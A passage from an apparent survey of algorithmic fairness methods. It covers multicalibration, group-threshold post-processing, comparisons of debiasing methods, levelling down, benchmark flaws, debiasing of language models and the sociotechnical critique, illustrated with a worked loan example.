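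The researchers used a version of the game to predict which of 1,994 US communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. They treated 18 attributes, mostly related to race, as protected and tried to equalise false positive rates. Most runs settled within about 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from an error of 12% with a violation of 0.025 to an error of 21% with no violation that the auditor could find. Predicting low crime everywhere would give an error of 30%, so removing the measured unfairness halved the model's improvement over that simple rule. The researchers measured all of this on the training data, and the "subgroups" were sets of communities rather than people.

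*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), a follow-up on four datasets, reports smaller losses in accuracy. It also confirms that gerrymandering happens without intent, since models trained to be fair on single attributes remained substantially unfair to subgroups.

Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores, by requiring them to be calibrated in a large collection of overlapping subgroups. It was slow to spread because the available methods could not handle very large datasets. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a method that runs in production on web-scale systems. It repeatedly trains small decision trees to find and correct the subgroups where scores are off. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard method that fits one correction curve for everyone, on 24 of 27 models. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence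 of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, proved that the calibration error on the training data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the guaranteed maximum error. Their experiments also show that training has to stop early, at a point chosen using held-out data.

### What the methods require

Somebody has to be able to retrain the model to use any of these methods, and has to know the group of each person in the training data. Agarwal and colleagues describe fairness without such labels as an open problem. The other requirements differ:

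| Method | Suitable models | Group needed for decisions? | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover (Kamishima and colleagues) | Models that output probabilities | Yes, in the original version | One training run per value of η |
| Covariance limit (Zafar and colleagues) | Logistic regression and similar models | No | One training run per value of c |
| Reductions (Agarwal and colleagues) | Any that accept weighted records | No | Many training runs |
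| Adversarial debiasing (Zhang and colleagues) | Any trained by gradient steps | No | A second model, and much tuning |
| Auditor and learner (Kearns and colleagues) | Any that accept weighted records | No, unless the model uses them | Up to thousands of training runs |

The computing time is rarely too long to be practical for tables of ordinary size. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) timed the reductions method on the Adult data with a popular tree-based model. On a laptop, the method took 20 seconds for two racial groups and 47 seconds for five, compared with 0.6 seconds to train the model once without constraints.

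Overfitting is a more serious problem. A very flexible model can label every training record correctly, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 100%. The model then already satisfies equal opportunity on the training data, so the constraint has no effect. Delaney and colleagues, who offer a competing toolkit, show this with three flexible models at their default settings. The reductions method left no gap in true positive rates on the training data, but left gaps of 7.5 to 11.8 percentage points on new data. Demographic parity is less exposed to this failure, because a model that labels every record correctly still violates it when the groups have different rates of positive labels.

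Large neural networks often fit their training data this closely. They also learn from small random batches, and a batch with only a few people from the smaller group gives a poor estimate of the gap. Researchers keep proposing penalties for these networks, such as the one in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025). In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) studied hard limits instead. They built a test from US census data and ran three recent algorithms that nobody had implemented before. They conclude that the field still has no widely accepted way to train such networks under constraints.

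## Changing the outputs of a finished model

A bank that cannot retrain a model can still change how it uses the model's scores. The simplest way is to set a separate threshold for each group. When the bank lowers a group's threshold, it lends to more of that group's good and bad borrowers, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate rise together. The bank can look for a pair of thresholds that achieves demographic parity or equal opportunity. Equalized odds is harder because both rates must match across groups, and the bank has only one threshold per group to adjust.

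### Equalized odds by lottery

Hardt and colleagues solve this problem by making some decisions at random. Suppose first that the vendor supplies only decisions, so the bank knows nothing about an applicant except the decision and the group. For each group, the bank can then choose two numbers: the probability of keeping an approval, and the probability of turning a refusal into an approval. Four extreme choices give these pairs of false positive rate and true positive rate:

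| Rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Keep the model's decisions | (0.30, 0.80) | (0.07, 0.67) |
| Reverse every decision | (0.70, 0.20) | (0.93, 0.33) |
| Approve everyone | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, the four rules give each group four points, which form the corners of a quadrilateral. The bank can reach all the points in that quadrilateral, and only those, by choosing among the rules at random. Equalized odds requires the same point for both groups, so the bank has to pick one where the two quadrilaterals overlap.

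The point with the fewest errors is on the upper left edge of the overlap, where the line from (0, 0) to group A's own point crosses the line from group B's own point to (1, 1). The false positive rate there is 5/18, or 28%, and the true positive rate is 20/27, or 74%. If the bank moved down the first line, it would lose more good borrowers than bad ones, and if it moved up the second, it would gain more bad borrowers than good ones.

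To reach this point, the bank randomly refuses 2 in 27 of the group A applicants the model approved and randomly approves 2 in 9 of the group B applicants it refused. The expected number of errors rises from 39 to about 54 per 200 applicants. Most of the increase comes from group B, where about 17 more people get loans and 14 of them default.

### What scores add

The bank can do better if it has the scores, because it can then choose which refused applicants to approve. As the threshold falls, a group's point moves along its ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the bank can reach any point between that curve and the diagonal. In the loan example, group B's curve is above group A's, so group A's curve sets the limit. The best common point is group A's current point, with a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 80%.

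Group A's decisions therefore stay as they are. In group B, the bank can lend to everyone with a score of 0.8, 40% of those with 0.4 and 20% of those with 0. The ten loans to people with a score of 0 look absurd, since those borrowers are certain to default. They are made because equalized odds requires the decisions to be as inaccurate for group B as for group A, even though the scores predict better for group B. Hardt and colleagues accept this inaccuracy because it gives the lender an incentive to predict better.

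Equal opportunity avoids those ten loans, because it sets no condition on people who would default:

| Rule | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 80% and 67% | 30% and 7% | 39 |
| Equalized odds, decisions only | 74% and 74% | 28% and 28% | 54 |
| Equalized odds, with scores | 80% and 80% | 30% and 30% | 51 |
| Equal opportunity, with scores | 80% and 80% | 30% and 16% | 41 |

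The last rule still needs a lottery among the people in group B with a score of 0.4, but only because the example has just three scores. With finely graded scores, one fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much fairness constraints would cost a lender. They assumed that a loan is profitable when the chance of default is below 18%, and compared the profit under each constraint with the maximum the lender could earn by setting a separate threshold for each racial group without any constraint. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The ranking probably matters more than the exact figures, which depend on the lender's assumed costs and on treating a default on any of a person's accounts as a default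 by that person.

### Allowing a small gap

Both the expected errors and the two rates are weighted sums of the probabilities the bank chooses. Finding the best rule is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. It is still a linear program if the bank lets the rates differ by at most ε instead of requiring them to be equal.

Suppose the bank has only the decisions and allows gaps of up to 10 percentage points. The best rule leaves group A alone and approves 9 in 65 of group B's refused applicants at random. The false positive rates are 30% for A and 20% for B, the true positive rates are 80% and 71%, and the expected number of errors is 47 instead of 54. In this case, going halfway to equality adds about half as many errors as going all the way.

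Delaney and colleagues credit Cruz and Hardt with an efficient program of this kind for scores. OxonFair, Delaney and colleagues' own toolkit, uses a grid search to choose one fixed threshold per group. They concede that randomised thresholds dominate this approach for equalized odds, but a grid search can also handle goals that are not weighted sums of the chosen probabilities, such as minimising the gap in positive predictive value. The toolkit also lets a bank set a minimum true positive rate for every group, which the bank cannot meet by levelling down.

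The search takes a fraction of a second for two to four groups and about 43 seconds for five, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) covers overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60. It shows that for several metrics, the best rule still thresholds the scores and needs only one adjustable number per group, rather than one for every combination of groups.

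### How good a corrected model can be

A correction that ignores the features could be much worse than a model trained to be fair from the start. Hardt and colleagues prove that it is not, provided that the scores are good. If the scores are the true probabilities of the outcome given everything known about each person, then some post-processed rule is as accurate as any rule that satisfies equalized odds. If they are only close to the true probabilities, then

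loss of the corrected rule ≤ loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 × d.

Here d measures how far the actual scores are from the ideal ones. Among people in the same group with the same outcome, it is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share above the threshold under the actual scores and the share under the ideal ones. If d is one percentage point, the corrected rule's error rate is at most 2.8 points above the best possible. Hardt and colleagues add that the best fair rule may itself be poor, and recommend that an institution look for better features and more data first.

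*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that post-processing can produce a much less accurate model than necessary when the condition on scores fails. Suppose half of all applicants would repay. Group membership matches the outcome in 95% of cases, a payment record matches it in 90%, and their errors are independent. The most accurate yes-or-no model uses only group membership. Post-processing then has only group membership to work with and can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring it, which leaves an error rate of 50%. A model that used only the payment record would have satisfied equalized odds with an error rate of 10%.

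This does not contradict the theorem, because the most accurate decisions can discard information that accurate probabilities would keep. But Woodworth and colleagues also construct cases in which a model that produces scores fails in the same way because it belongs to a restricted class, such as linear models limited to a few features. Every practical model is restricted in some way. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using both approaches, with a fairness constraint during training and a correction on fresh data afterwards.

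Post-processing methods in general have the advantage that they can use fresh data. Delaney and colleagues set thresholds on held-out data for the three kinds of flexible model on which the reductions method had left large gaps. On new data, the gaps in true positive rates were only 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and accuracy was at most 2 points lower than under the reductions method. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports that in-processing could be more accurate but usually could not reach the same high levels of fairness. Post-processing also did better in a large comparison of fairness methods.

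### Keeping scores calibrated

Group thresholds change decisions but not scores. Some institutions pass on the scores themselves, for example to a judge, and want them to stay calibrated within groups. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) examined how equal error rates can be across groups while keeping scores calibrated within each group. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they define error rates using average scores. The false negative rate is the average shortfall from 1 among people who have the outcome, and the false positive rate is the average score among the rest.

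"On Fairness and Calibration" (Pleiss et al., 2017) proves that when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, calibrated scores can equalize only one error rate (false positive or false negative), or one weighted combination of the two. Its method is to withhold information about some members of the group with the lower error rate. The institution chooses them at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, and the group's error rate rises until it matches the other's.

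In the loan example, the false negative rates by this definition are 0.28 in group A and 0.33 in group B. If everyone in group A had a score equal to the group's base rate of 0.6, the group's false negative rate would be 0.40. To match group B, the bank therefore has to replace (0.333 − 0.28) / (0.40 − 0.28), or 44%, of group A's scores. This raises group A's false positive rate from 0.42 to 0.50, further from group B's 0.14. A score of 0.6 also reaches the bank's threshold, so everyone whose score the bank replaces gets a loan, and the gap between the groups' true positive rates in the actual loan decisions widens from 13 percentage points to 22.

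Equalizing the false positive rates instead is impossible. Group B's rate would have to rise from 0.14 to 0.42, but even predicting the base rate of 0.3 for everyone in the group would raise it only to 0.3. Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle in the COMPAS data. On the Adult data, they could equalize false negative rates between women and men, but the gap in false positive rates grew. The method did little harm only on a dataset of heart patients, where the groups' weighted error rates were already nearly equal.

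If the original scores are the best available, no other method can satisfy the same two conditions with fewer errors. Pleiss and colleagues therefore advise institutions to consider choosing either calibration or equal error rates. In the COMPAS case, they also advise improving prediction for Black defendants.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) adopts a stricter form of calibration called multicalibration. It requires scores to be calibrated for many subgroups, such as all those that four attributes can define, rather than only for a few large groups. This rules out scoring everyone at their group's average if the subgroups within a group repay at different rates.

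The algorithm starts with any set of scores and repeatedly searches for a subgroup in which people with about the same score have the outcome noticeably more or less often than that score implies. It then shifts their scores by the difference. For example, 10 of the 25 people in group B with a score of 0.4 repay. If 10 of the 25 are self-employed and 7 of those repay, compared with 3 of the other 15, the algorithm raises the self-employed applicants' scores to 0.7 and lowers the others' to 0.2. At a threshold of 0.6, the bank now lends to the ten self-employed applicants.

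Each correction also makes the scores more accurate. In this example, the sum of squared differences between score and outcome falls from 6.0 to 4.5. This is why multicalibration, unlike equalized odds, barely reduces accuracy. The process has to stop because each correction lowers the sum by at least a minimum amount, and the sum can't fall below zero. Finding the subgroups takes the most computation, as it does for Kearns and colleagues' auditor.

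Multicalibration does not equalize error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example where it should not. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so an accurate genetic test may produce more false positives among them, and lowering their scores to close that gap would help nobody. Multicalibration also treats the recorded outcomes as accurate, so it cannot correct label bias.

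Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested two multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, with 10 to 20 subgroups in most cases. Ordinary neural networks, random forests and logistic regression were usually already close to multicalibrated. On four of the datasets, correction reduced the worst subgroup's calibration error by at most about 0.01. On the fifth, a set of mortgage records, the reduction was 0.03 to 0.07.

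Correction helped more with models whose scores were poorly calibrated, and with images and text. In one test on medical images, the worst subgroup's error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. But isotonic regression, which fits one rising curve from old scores to new ones for the whole population, often did nearly as well and needed no tuning. On a set of online comments, its error was 0.032, against 0.043 for multicalibration. The multicalibration algorithms were also very sensitive to their settings, and they needed held-out data that could otherwise have gone into training.

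Theory gives a reason to expect this. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that low prediction error often implies calibration within groups, and *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) extends the idea to many subgroups, though it assumes idealised training.

*MCGrad* reports more favourable results for newer algorithms. Across 11 datasets and a very large collection of subgroups, its method reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the 2017 algorithm. However, the error measure reflects the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration, so even slight miscalibration counts heavily in large datasets, and some of these have over 3 million records. The reductions therefore need not mean large changes in anyone's score. A sensible first step is to measure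 calibration in the subgroups that matter and try a simple correction.

### Objections to lotteries and to using the group

Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to random decisions, especially in health care and criminal justice. Two applicants from group A may have identical records, but one is denied a loan at random. Neither can learn from the outcome or do anything to change it.

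An institution can often avoid the lottery by choosing equal opportunity, or by using fixed thresholds and accepting a small gap. Under exact equalized odds, it cannot always do so. Woodworth and colleagues point out that the only non-random rules that qualify may be to approve everyone or no one. With finely graded scores, the institution can confine the lottery to people between two thresholds. A fixed cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary for people just above and below it.

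That defence works for borderline cases, but it does not cover the decisions-only correction, which gives a refused applicant with a score of 0 the same chance of acceptance as one with 0.4, or the withholding of scores from people regardless of their records. Pleiss and colleagues reply that a method without coin tosses that met the same conditions would make at least as many errors. So part of what seems wrong with the lottery is the levelling down, which would remain without the lottery.

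The other objection is that Hardt and colleagues' method needs each new applicant's group, while most in-processing methods need it only during training. The bank may not have this information, and the law may forbid its use. Delaney and colleagues train a second classifier to guess the group, then set thresholds for the guessed groups so as to bring the true groups' rates together. The method in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* also works without the applicant's group at decision time.

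*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) covers the case where the institution sees only a deliberately scrambled version of each person's group. Applying the original method to the scrambled groups does not guarantee equalized odds for the real groups, but a modified linear program can. These methods solve the problem of missing data, but they do not answer the objection that group membership should play no part in a decision. A bank that guesses an applicant's group and then applies that group's threshold is still using group membership.

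## How well the methods do in controlled comparisons

Theory does not settle which debiasing method works best. Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing good scores is nearly as accurate as any other way of achieving equalized odds, but Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which it is much less accurate. Experiments are needed to show which result applies to real data, and many early experiments did not compare the methods under the same conditions.

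### Comparing like with like

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify two faults in earlier comparisons. Researchers typically made post-processing equalise error rates exactly but let rival methods leave a gap, which can by itself make those methods more accurate. The methods also started from different underlying models, so an apparent improvement could come from a better model rather than a better debiasing method.

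A linear program that allows a chosen gap fixes the first fault. For the second, Cruz and Hardt introduce "unprocessing", roughly the reverse of post-processing:

1. Take any trained model, including one trained to be fair, and keep its scores.
2. Replace its thresholds with those that give the fewest errors in each group, ignoring fairness.
3. Do this for every model and pick the one that is now the most accurate.
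4. Set new group thresholds on that model's scores for each permitted gap in error rates.
5. Compare the results with all the original models on new data.

Suppose a vendor offers the bank a model with equal error rates across groups that makes 55 errors on the 200 loan applicants. The bank's own model makes 39 errors, but its false positive rates differ by 23 percentage points, so neither model is better on both accuracy and fairness. If the vendor's scores still give 45 errors after unprocessing, they are worse than the bank's scores. The bank should then correct its own model, which reaches equalized odds with 51 errors, four fewer than the vendor's model.

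Cruz and Hardt tested 20 ways of training a model. Four were ordinary, and the other 16 paired an ordinary model with one of five pre-processing or in-processing methods. They trained 50 versions of each, with randomly chosen settings, on each of five tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. These datasets had 0.6 to 2.3 million records, and the protected attribute was race, with four groups. They repeated the experiment with two groups and on a medical survey of about 49,000 records, for a total of 11,000 models.

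In all 11 evaluations, group thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within statistical error. Learned fair representations could reach small gaps, but only with a large loss of accuracy. The reductions method did better, but took 10 to 100 times as long to train as the underlying ordinary model. Finding thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available.

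Fairness methods may still be useful despite this result. In three of the five census tasks, the model with the most accurate scores after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing may have helped. They advise choosing the most accurate model, regardless of how it was trained, and then setting the thresholds.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this finding. It proves that the best possible trade-offs between fairness and performance come from applying a separate threshold for each group to the true probability of the outcome. An in-processing method that finds such a trade-off therefore imitates group thresholds, as the reductions method did in the loan example, even if its designers didn't intend this. An institution that uses such a method may in effect be applying group thresholds even if it rejects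 them on principle.

According to the overview *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), in-processing typically gives the best trade-off because it optimises accuracy and fairness together. Cruz and Hardt's experiments contradict this for tabular data and equalized odds when the institution may use group membership in its decisions. They did not test images, text, or cases where the institution may not use group membership, and they could include only methods with usable public code. Hardt co-invented the post-processing method that performed best, but the code and the results for every model are public.

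### Levelling down

Two methods can produce the same gap with very different effects on people. Suppose the bank wants equal opportunity. It could refuse a random one in six of the group A applicants it would have approved, or lend to ten more people in group B, four of whom would repay:

| | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap | Good borrowers with a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 80% | 67% | 13 points | 68 |
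| Fewer loans in group A | 67% | 67% | 0 | 60 |
| More loans in group B | 80% | 80% | 0 | 72 |

The first change is levelling down, because eight good borrowers in group A lose their loans and nobody in group B gains one. Judged only by the gap, though, both changes are equally fair. Critics, including Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, call this way of measuring fairness strictly egalitarian, because it ignores how well each group does.

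Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, examined who gains and who loses when the data are tables. They applied eight debiasing methods to 32 tasks, which combined five datasets, three protected attributes and four kinds of model, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The average rates for four of the methods were:

| Method | Selection rate, better-off group | Selection rate, other group | True positive rate, better-off group | True positive rate, other group |
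|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| FairSMOTE (adds artificial records) | 46.2% | 39.7% | 66.9% | 68.7% |

Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the better-off group's selection rate fell significantly in 52%. The disadvantaged group's rate rose in 64% and fell in only 3%. When the researchers considered two protected attributes at once, the least favoured of the four groups gained in 57 of 84 cases. Debiasing on tabular data therefore usually helps the disadvantaged group and harms the better-off one.

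The gains and losses are unequal, although Chen and colleagues call this pattern "zero-sum". In percentage points, adversarial debiasing lowered one group's selection rate more than four times as much as it raised the other's, while post-processing raised one group's rate nearly twice as much as it lowered the other's. Some of the gains are also doubtful. Post-processing raised the disadvantaged group's true positive rate by about 3 points and its false positive rate by about 6. Chen and colleagues count both increases as benefits because a positive decision is favourable, even if it is a loan the borrower cannot repay.

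Chen and colleagues review earlier studies of images and text, which found more levelling down. One explanation is that large neural networks overfit even under a fairness constraint, and then do worse for every group on new data. In the experiments on tabular data, the debiased models still made errors on 9% of the training records, and debiasing affected each group similarly in training and testing.

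### Helping one group without harming another

Chen and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, which was to use MirrorFair only for the disadvantaged group and keep the ordinary model's predictions for everyone else. MirrorFair combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on data where the protected attribute is swapped. Compared with using MirrorFair for everyone, the disadvantaged group's selection rate was no different in 31 of the 32 tasks, and the advantaged group's was higher in 19. Accuracy was no different in 28. Yet the gap in selection rates was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one, so using MirrorFair for everyone would score better on parity, even though it left the advantaged group worse off and the disadvantaged group no better off.

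A drawback of the remedy is that it raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the usual version. A lender with enough capital can make the extra loans, but a university with a fixed number of places can admit one more applicant only by turning away another.

An institution can also aim to help the worst-off group rather than close the gap between groups. In the model analysed in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers either group's acceptance rate, while giving more weight to closing the gap may mean accepting fewer people from the better-off group. OxonFair's option to set a minimum true positive rate for every group serves the same purpose.

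Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, required a debiased model to predict at least as well for every group as an ordinary model. They carefully tuned the ordinary model, including its optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights during training), and compared it with 13 other methods on seven image datasets, using more than 10,000 hours on high-end GPUs. Most of the methods did not reliably beat the ordinary model. The choice of optimizer alone affected both accuracy and fairness, so researchers who tune their own method but not the ordinary model can report an improvement that isn't real.

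One of the collections contains photographs of skin lesions, some of them malignant, from younger and older patients. The results for three methods, measured by AUC, were:

| Training | AUC, all patients | AUC, worse-off group | Gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.041 |
| With a penalty on group differences | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.031 |
| With randomly altered images | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.050 |

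The penalty narrowed the gap by making predictions worse for both groups, which in medicine could mean more missed cancers. Data augmentation, a standard technique that trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images, was the only method that passed the no-harm test on all seven collections. Tan and colleagues recommend trying it before any specialised fairness method. They also credit it with reducing disparities, but by their own figures the accuracy or AUC gap between groups grew slightly on five of the seven collections, so it is better described as improving predictions for everyone than as making them equal.

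Group thresholds had mixed results. On the skin lesions, OxonFair raised a score for equalized odds from 87 to 99, where 100 is perfect. On Facet, a collection of photographs of people, it lowered the score from 96 to 83. Tan and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well it predicted for each group, so their comparison did not directly test Cruz and Hardt's finding.

In the same benchmark, Tan and colleagues also tested large models from 2024 and 2025 that answer questions about images, without training them further. Larger versions were usually more accurate, but not reliably fairer. From the smallest to the largest version of Gemma 3, the average accuracy gap between groups fell from 10.5 to 3.2 percentage points. From the smaller to the larger of two Llama 3.2 models, it rose from 10.1 to 11.1.

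### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can also replace the bank's classifier. The user turns each row of a table into a sentence, adds some labelled examples and asks for a prediction. Debiasing then mainly means choosing the examples, for instance by taking equal numbers from each group.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such strategies with eight traditional debiasing methods on data about income, reoffending and credit card default. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with 16 examples in each prompt. The traditional methods were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons and predicted significantly better in 20 of 24. The difference was largest for race in the reoffending data (COMPAS), where the average gap in true positive rates was 49 percentage points for the language model and about 9 for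 the traditional methods. With no examples in the prompt, the language model's gap was 78 points.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on the Adult data with four stronger models, including GPT-5. The traditional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. The four models date from 2025, so the comparison does not cover the best models of late 2026. A language model did much better when the researchers trained it on the full training set instead of giving it 16 examples. It was then more accurate than the traditional methods in 37.5% of comparisons, but never significantly fairer.

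Earlier papers had reported better results for language models, and Li and colleagues trace much of the difference to the test data. Those papers used test sets with equal numbers of high-earning women, low-earning women, high-earning men and low-earning men. When Li and colleagues tested the same strategies on random samples from the Adult data, the gap in selection rates more than doubled and the gap in true positive rates grew by half.

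The first increase is largely arithmetic, because a balanced test set removes the part of the gap that comes from different base rates. The second increase may be partly noise. A random sample of 512 people from the Adult data contains only about 19 high-earning women, so chance alone can produce a large gap.

### Why benchmarks mislead

The datasets used most often have known defects. Hort and colleagues note that conclusions from Adult can change with the income cut-off, and there is no fairness-based reason to prefer $50,000. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because other researchers had found serious problems in how the data were gathered, including features that reveal the outcome. Chen and colleagues used the German credit dataset to measure fairness between women and men, but Cruz and Hardt avoided it because it has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973 to 1975, and encodes sex in a way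 that makes it impossible to recover.

Newer data can also be uninformative. When Cruz and Hardt kept only the two largest racial groups, the most accurate model's error rates for the two groups differed by less than one percentage point in two of the five census tasks, even without a fairness constraint. Almost any method will appear to work on such data. Tan and colleagues give a similar warning about Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background misleads the model. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but few did so on photographs of people.

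Small test sets make results unstable. Suppose a test set contains 50 good borrowers from each group, and a model's true positive rate is really 70% in both. Chance alone will produce a gap of about 7 percentage points on average, and a different random split of the data will give a different gap. A single run can therefore make a useless method look effective. Of the 324 publications with experiments that Hort and colleagues surveyed, only 143 state how many times the researchers repeated them.

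Many papers also test too little. The average publication used 2.7 datasets, and 70% of publications tried their method on only one kind of model. The survey counts 109 fairness metrics, but 45% of the publications used just one, most often the difference in selection rates. Of the publications that proposed a pre-processing method, 44% did not compare it with any other debiasing method. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces a shared testing framework for pre-processing methods, which previously had no standard one.

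Even metrics with the same name can differ. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both report the "average odds difference", which averages the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Chen and colleagues keep the signs of the gaps, so the two can cancel. If group A's true positive rate is 10 points higher than group B's and its false positive rate is 10 points lower, the result is zero, although the model is clearly worse for group B. Li and colleagues average the absolute values and would report 10 points.

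### Debiasing what a language model writes

Debiasing a language model that writes text usually means making it less likely to express or favor stereotypes. Some techniques add an instruction to the prompt, while others retrain the model or change its internal calculations.

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four prompting techniques and four training techniques on seven models. In one question, a jogger and a wheelchair user share an office, and the model has to say which of them is productive. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The score is the percentage of answers that avoid the stereotype. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step about avoiding bias raised its score from 47% to 92%. On average, prompting scored higher than training for all six models that were tested with both.

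However, the score also counts the opposite guess as free of bias, so a model that always picked one of the two people at random would get 50%. Six of the seven models started within 6 points of that figure. Much of the improvement probably came from models declining to guess, which is right for these questions but is weak evidence of how they would do on questions that have an answer.

Reducing one bias can increase others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four techniques on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each experiment targeted one category of stereotype (race, gender, religion or profession) and measured the effect on all four categories. The overall score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments, while 31.5% of the measurements in untargeted categories got significantly worse.

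These percentages do not refer to bias alone. The overall score is

coherence × min(s, 100 − s) / 50,

where coherence is how often the model prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one, and s is how often it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. Both are percentages, and the ideal value of s is 50. A model with a coherence of 90 and an s of 60 scores 72. If debiasing reduces s to 55 but coherence to 78, the score falls to about 70, although the model is less biased. Measured by s alone, the most successful technique, which edits some of the model's weights, reduced the targeted bias in 72.5% of its experiments, and the least successful in 35%.

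Chand and colleagues also plot the changes in s alone, and another bias often rose when the targeted one fell. They suggest that the models learned these categories from text that closely links them, so changing how a model represents gender also disturbs what it has learned about religion. Religion showed the largest side effects, good and bad, but the test has only 78 questions about it, so some of these effects are probably noise.

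Xu and colleagues got better results with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Training against one type of bias also reduced others. The two findings are compatible, because Chand and colleagues did not test that technique. The studies also measured bias differently, as Chand and colleagues used the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, while Xu and colleagues judged the answers it wrote.

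## The abstraction critique, and what is left out when only the model is examined

Benchmarks of debiasing methods score a trained model on a table of groups, outcomes and decisions. Selbst and colleagues object to this way of working, whichever method wins. Their target is abstraction, the habit of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. Their argument runs as follows:

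1. Researchers who work on fair machine learning draw a boundary around the model, its inputs and its outputs, and treat fairness as a property of what lies inside.
2. Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice.
3. A model is only one part of such a system.
4. Calling a model fair apart from its social setting is therefore a category error, which means applying a word to the wrong kind of thing.

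The first premise describes nearly all the published metrics and methods, and few people would deny the third. The argument depends on the second.

The criticism comes partly from inside the field. Andrew Selbst is a lawyer, Janet Vertesi is a sociologist and danah boyd studies technology and society. Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian are computer scientists who helped to invent the feature repair of Feldman and colleagues, and the critique cites that work among its own examples of over-abstraction. The five say they are not attacking individual papers, most of which they call "excellent on their own terms". They object to the field's general method. Their five traps are:

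- **Framing:** researchers fail to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold.
- **Portability:** people reuse a method designed for one social setting in another, where it may mislead or do harm.
- **Formalism:** a mathematical definition leaves out parts of what fairness means, such as fair procedure and the right to contest a decision.
- **Ripple effect:** a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the institution that adopts it.
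- **Solutionism:** researchers overlook the possibility that the best answer involves no technology.

The complaint is still common. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of humanities research, found 20 articles that criticise AI practitioners for treating sociotechnical problems as technical and formal ones.

### Three frames and a bail hearing

Selbst and colleagues explain the framing trap by comparing three places to draw the boundary of an analysis. In the algorithmic frame, an analyst takes the features and labels as given and asks only how well the model predicts the labels on new data. Fairness cannot be defined in this frame. In the data frame, the analyst also questions the features and labels and adds information about people's groups. The metrics and debiasing methods for the loan example belong to this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that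 act on the model's output, such as a loan officer who can overrule the score.

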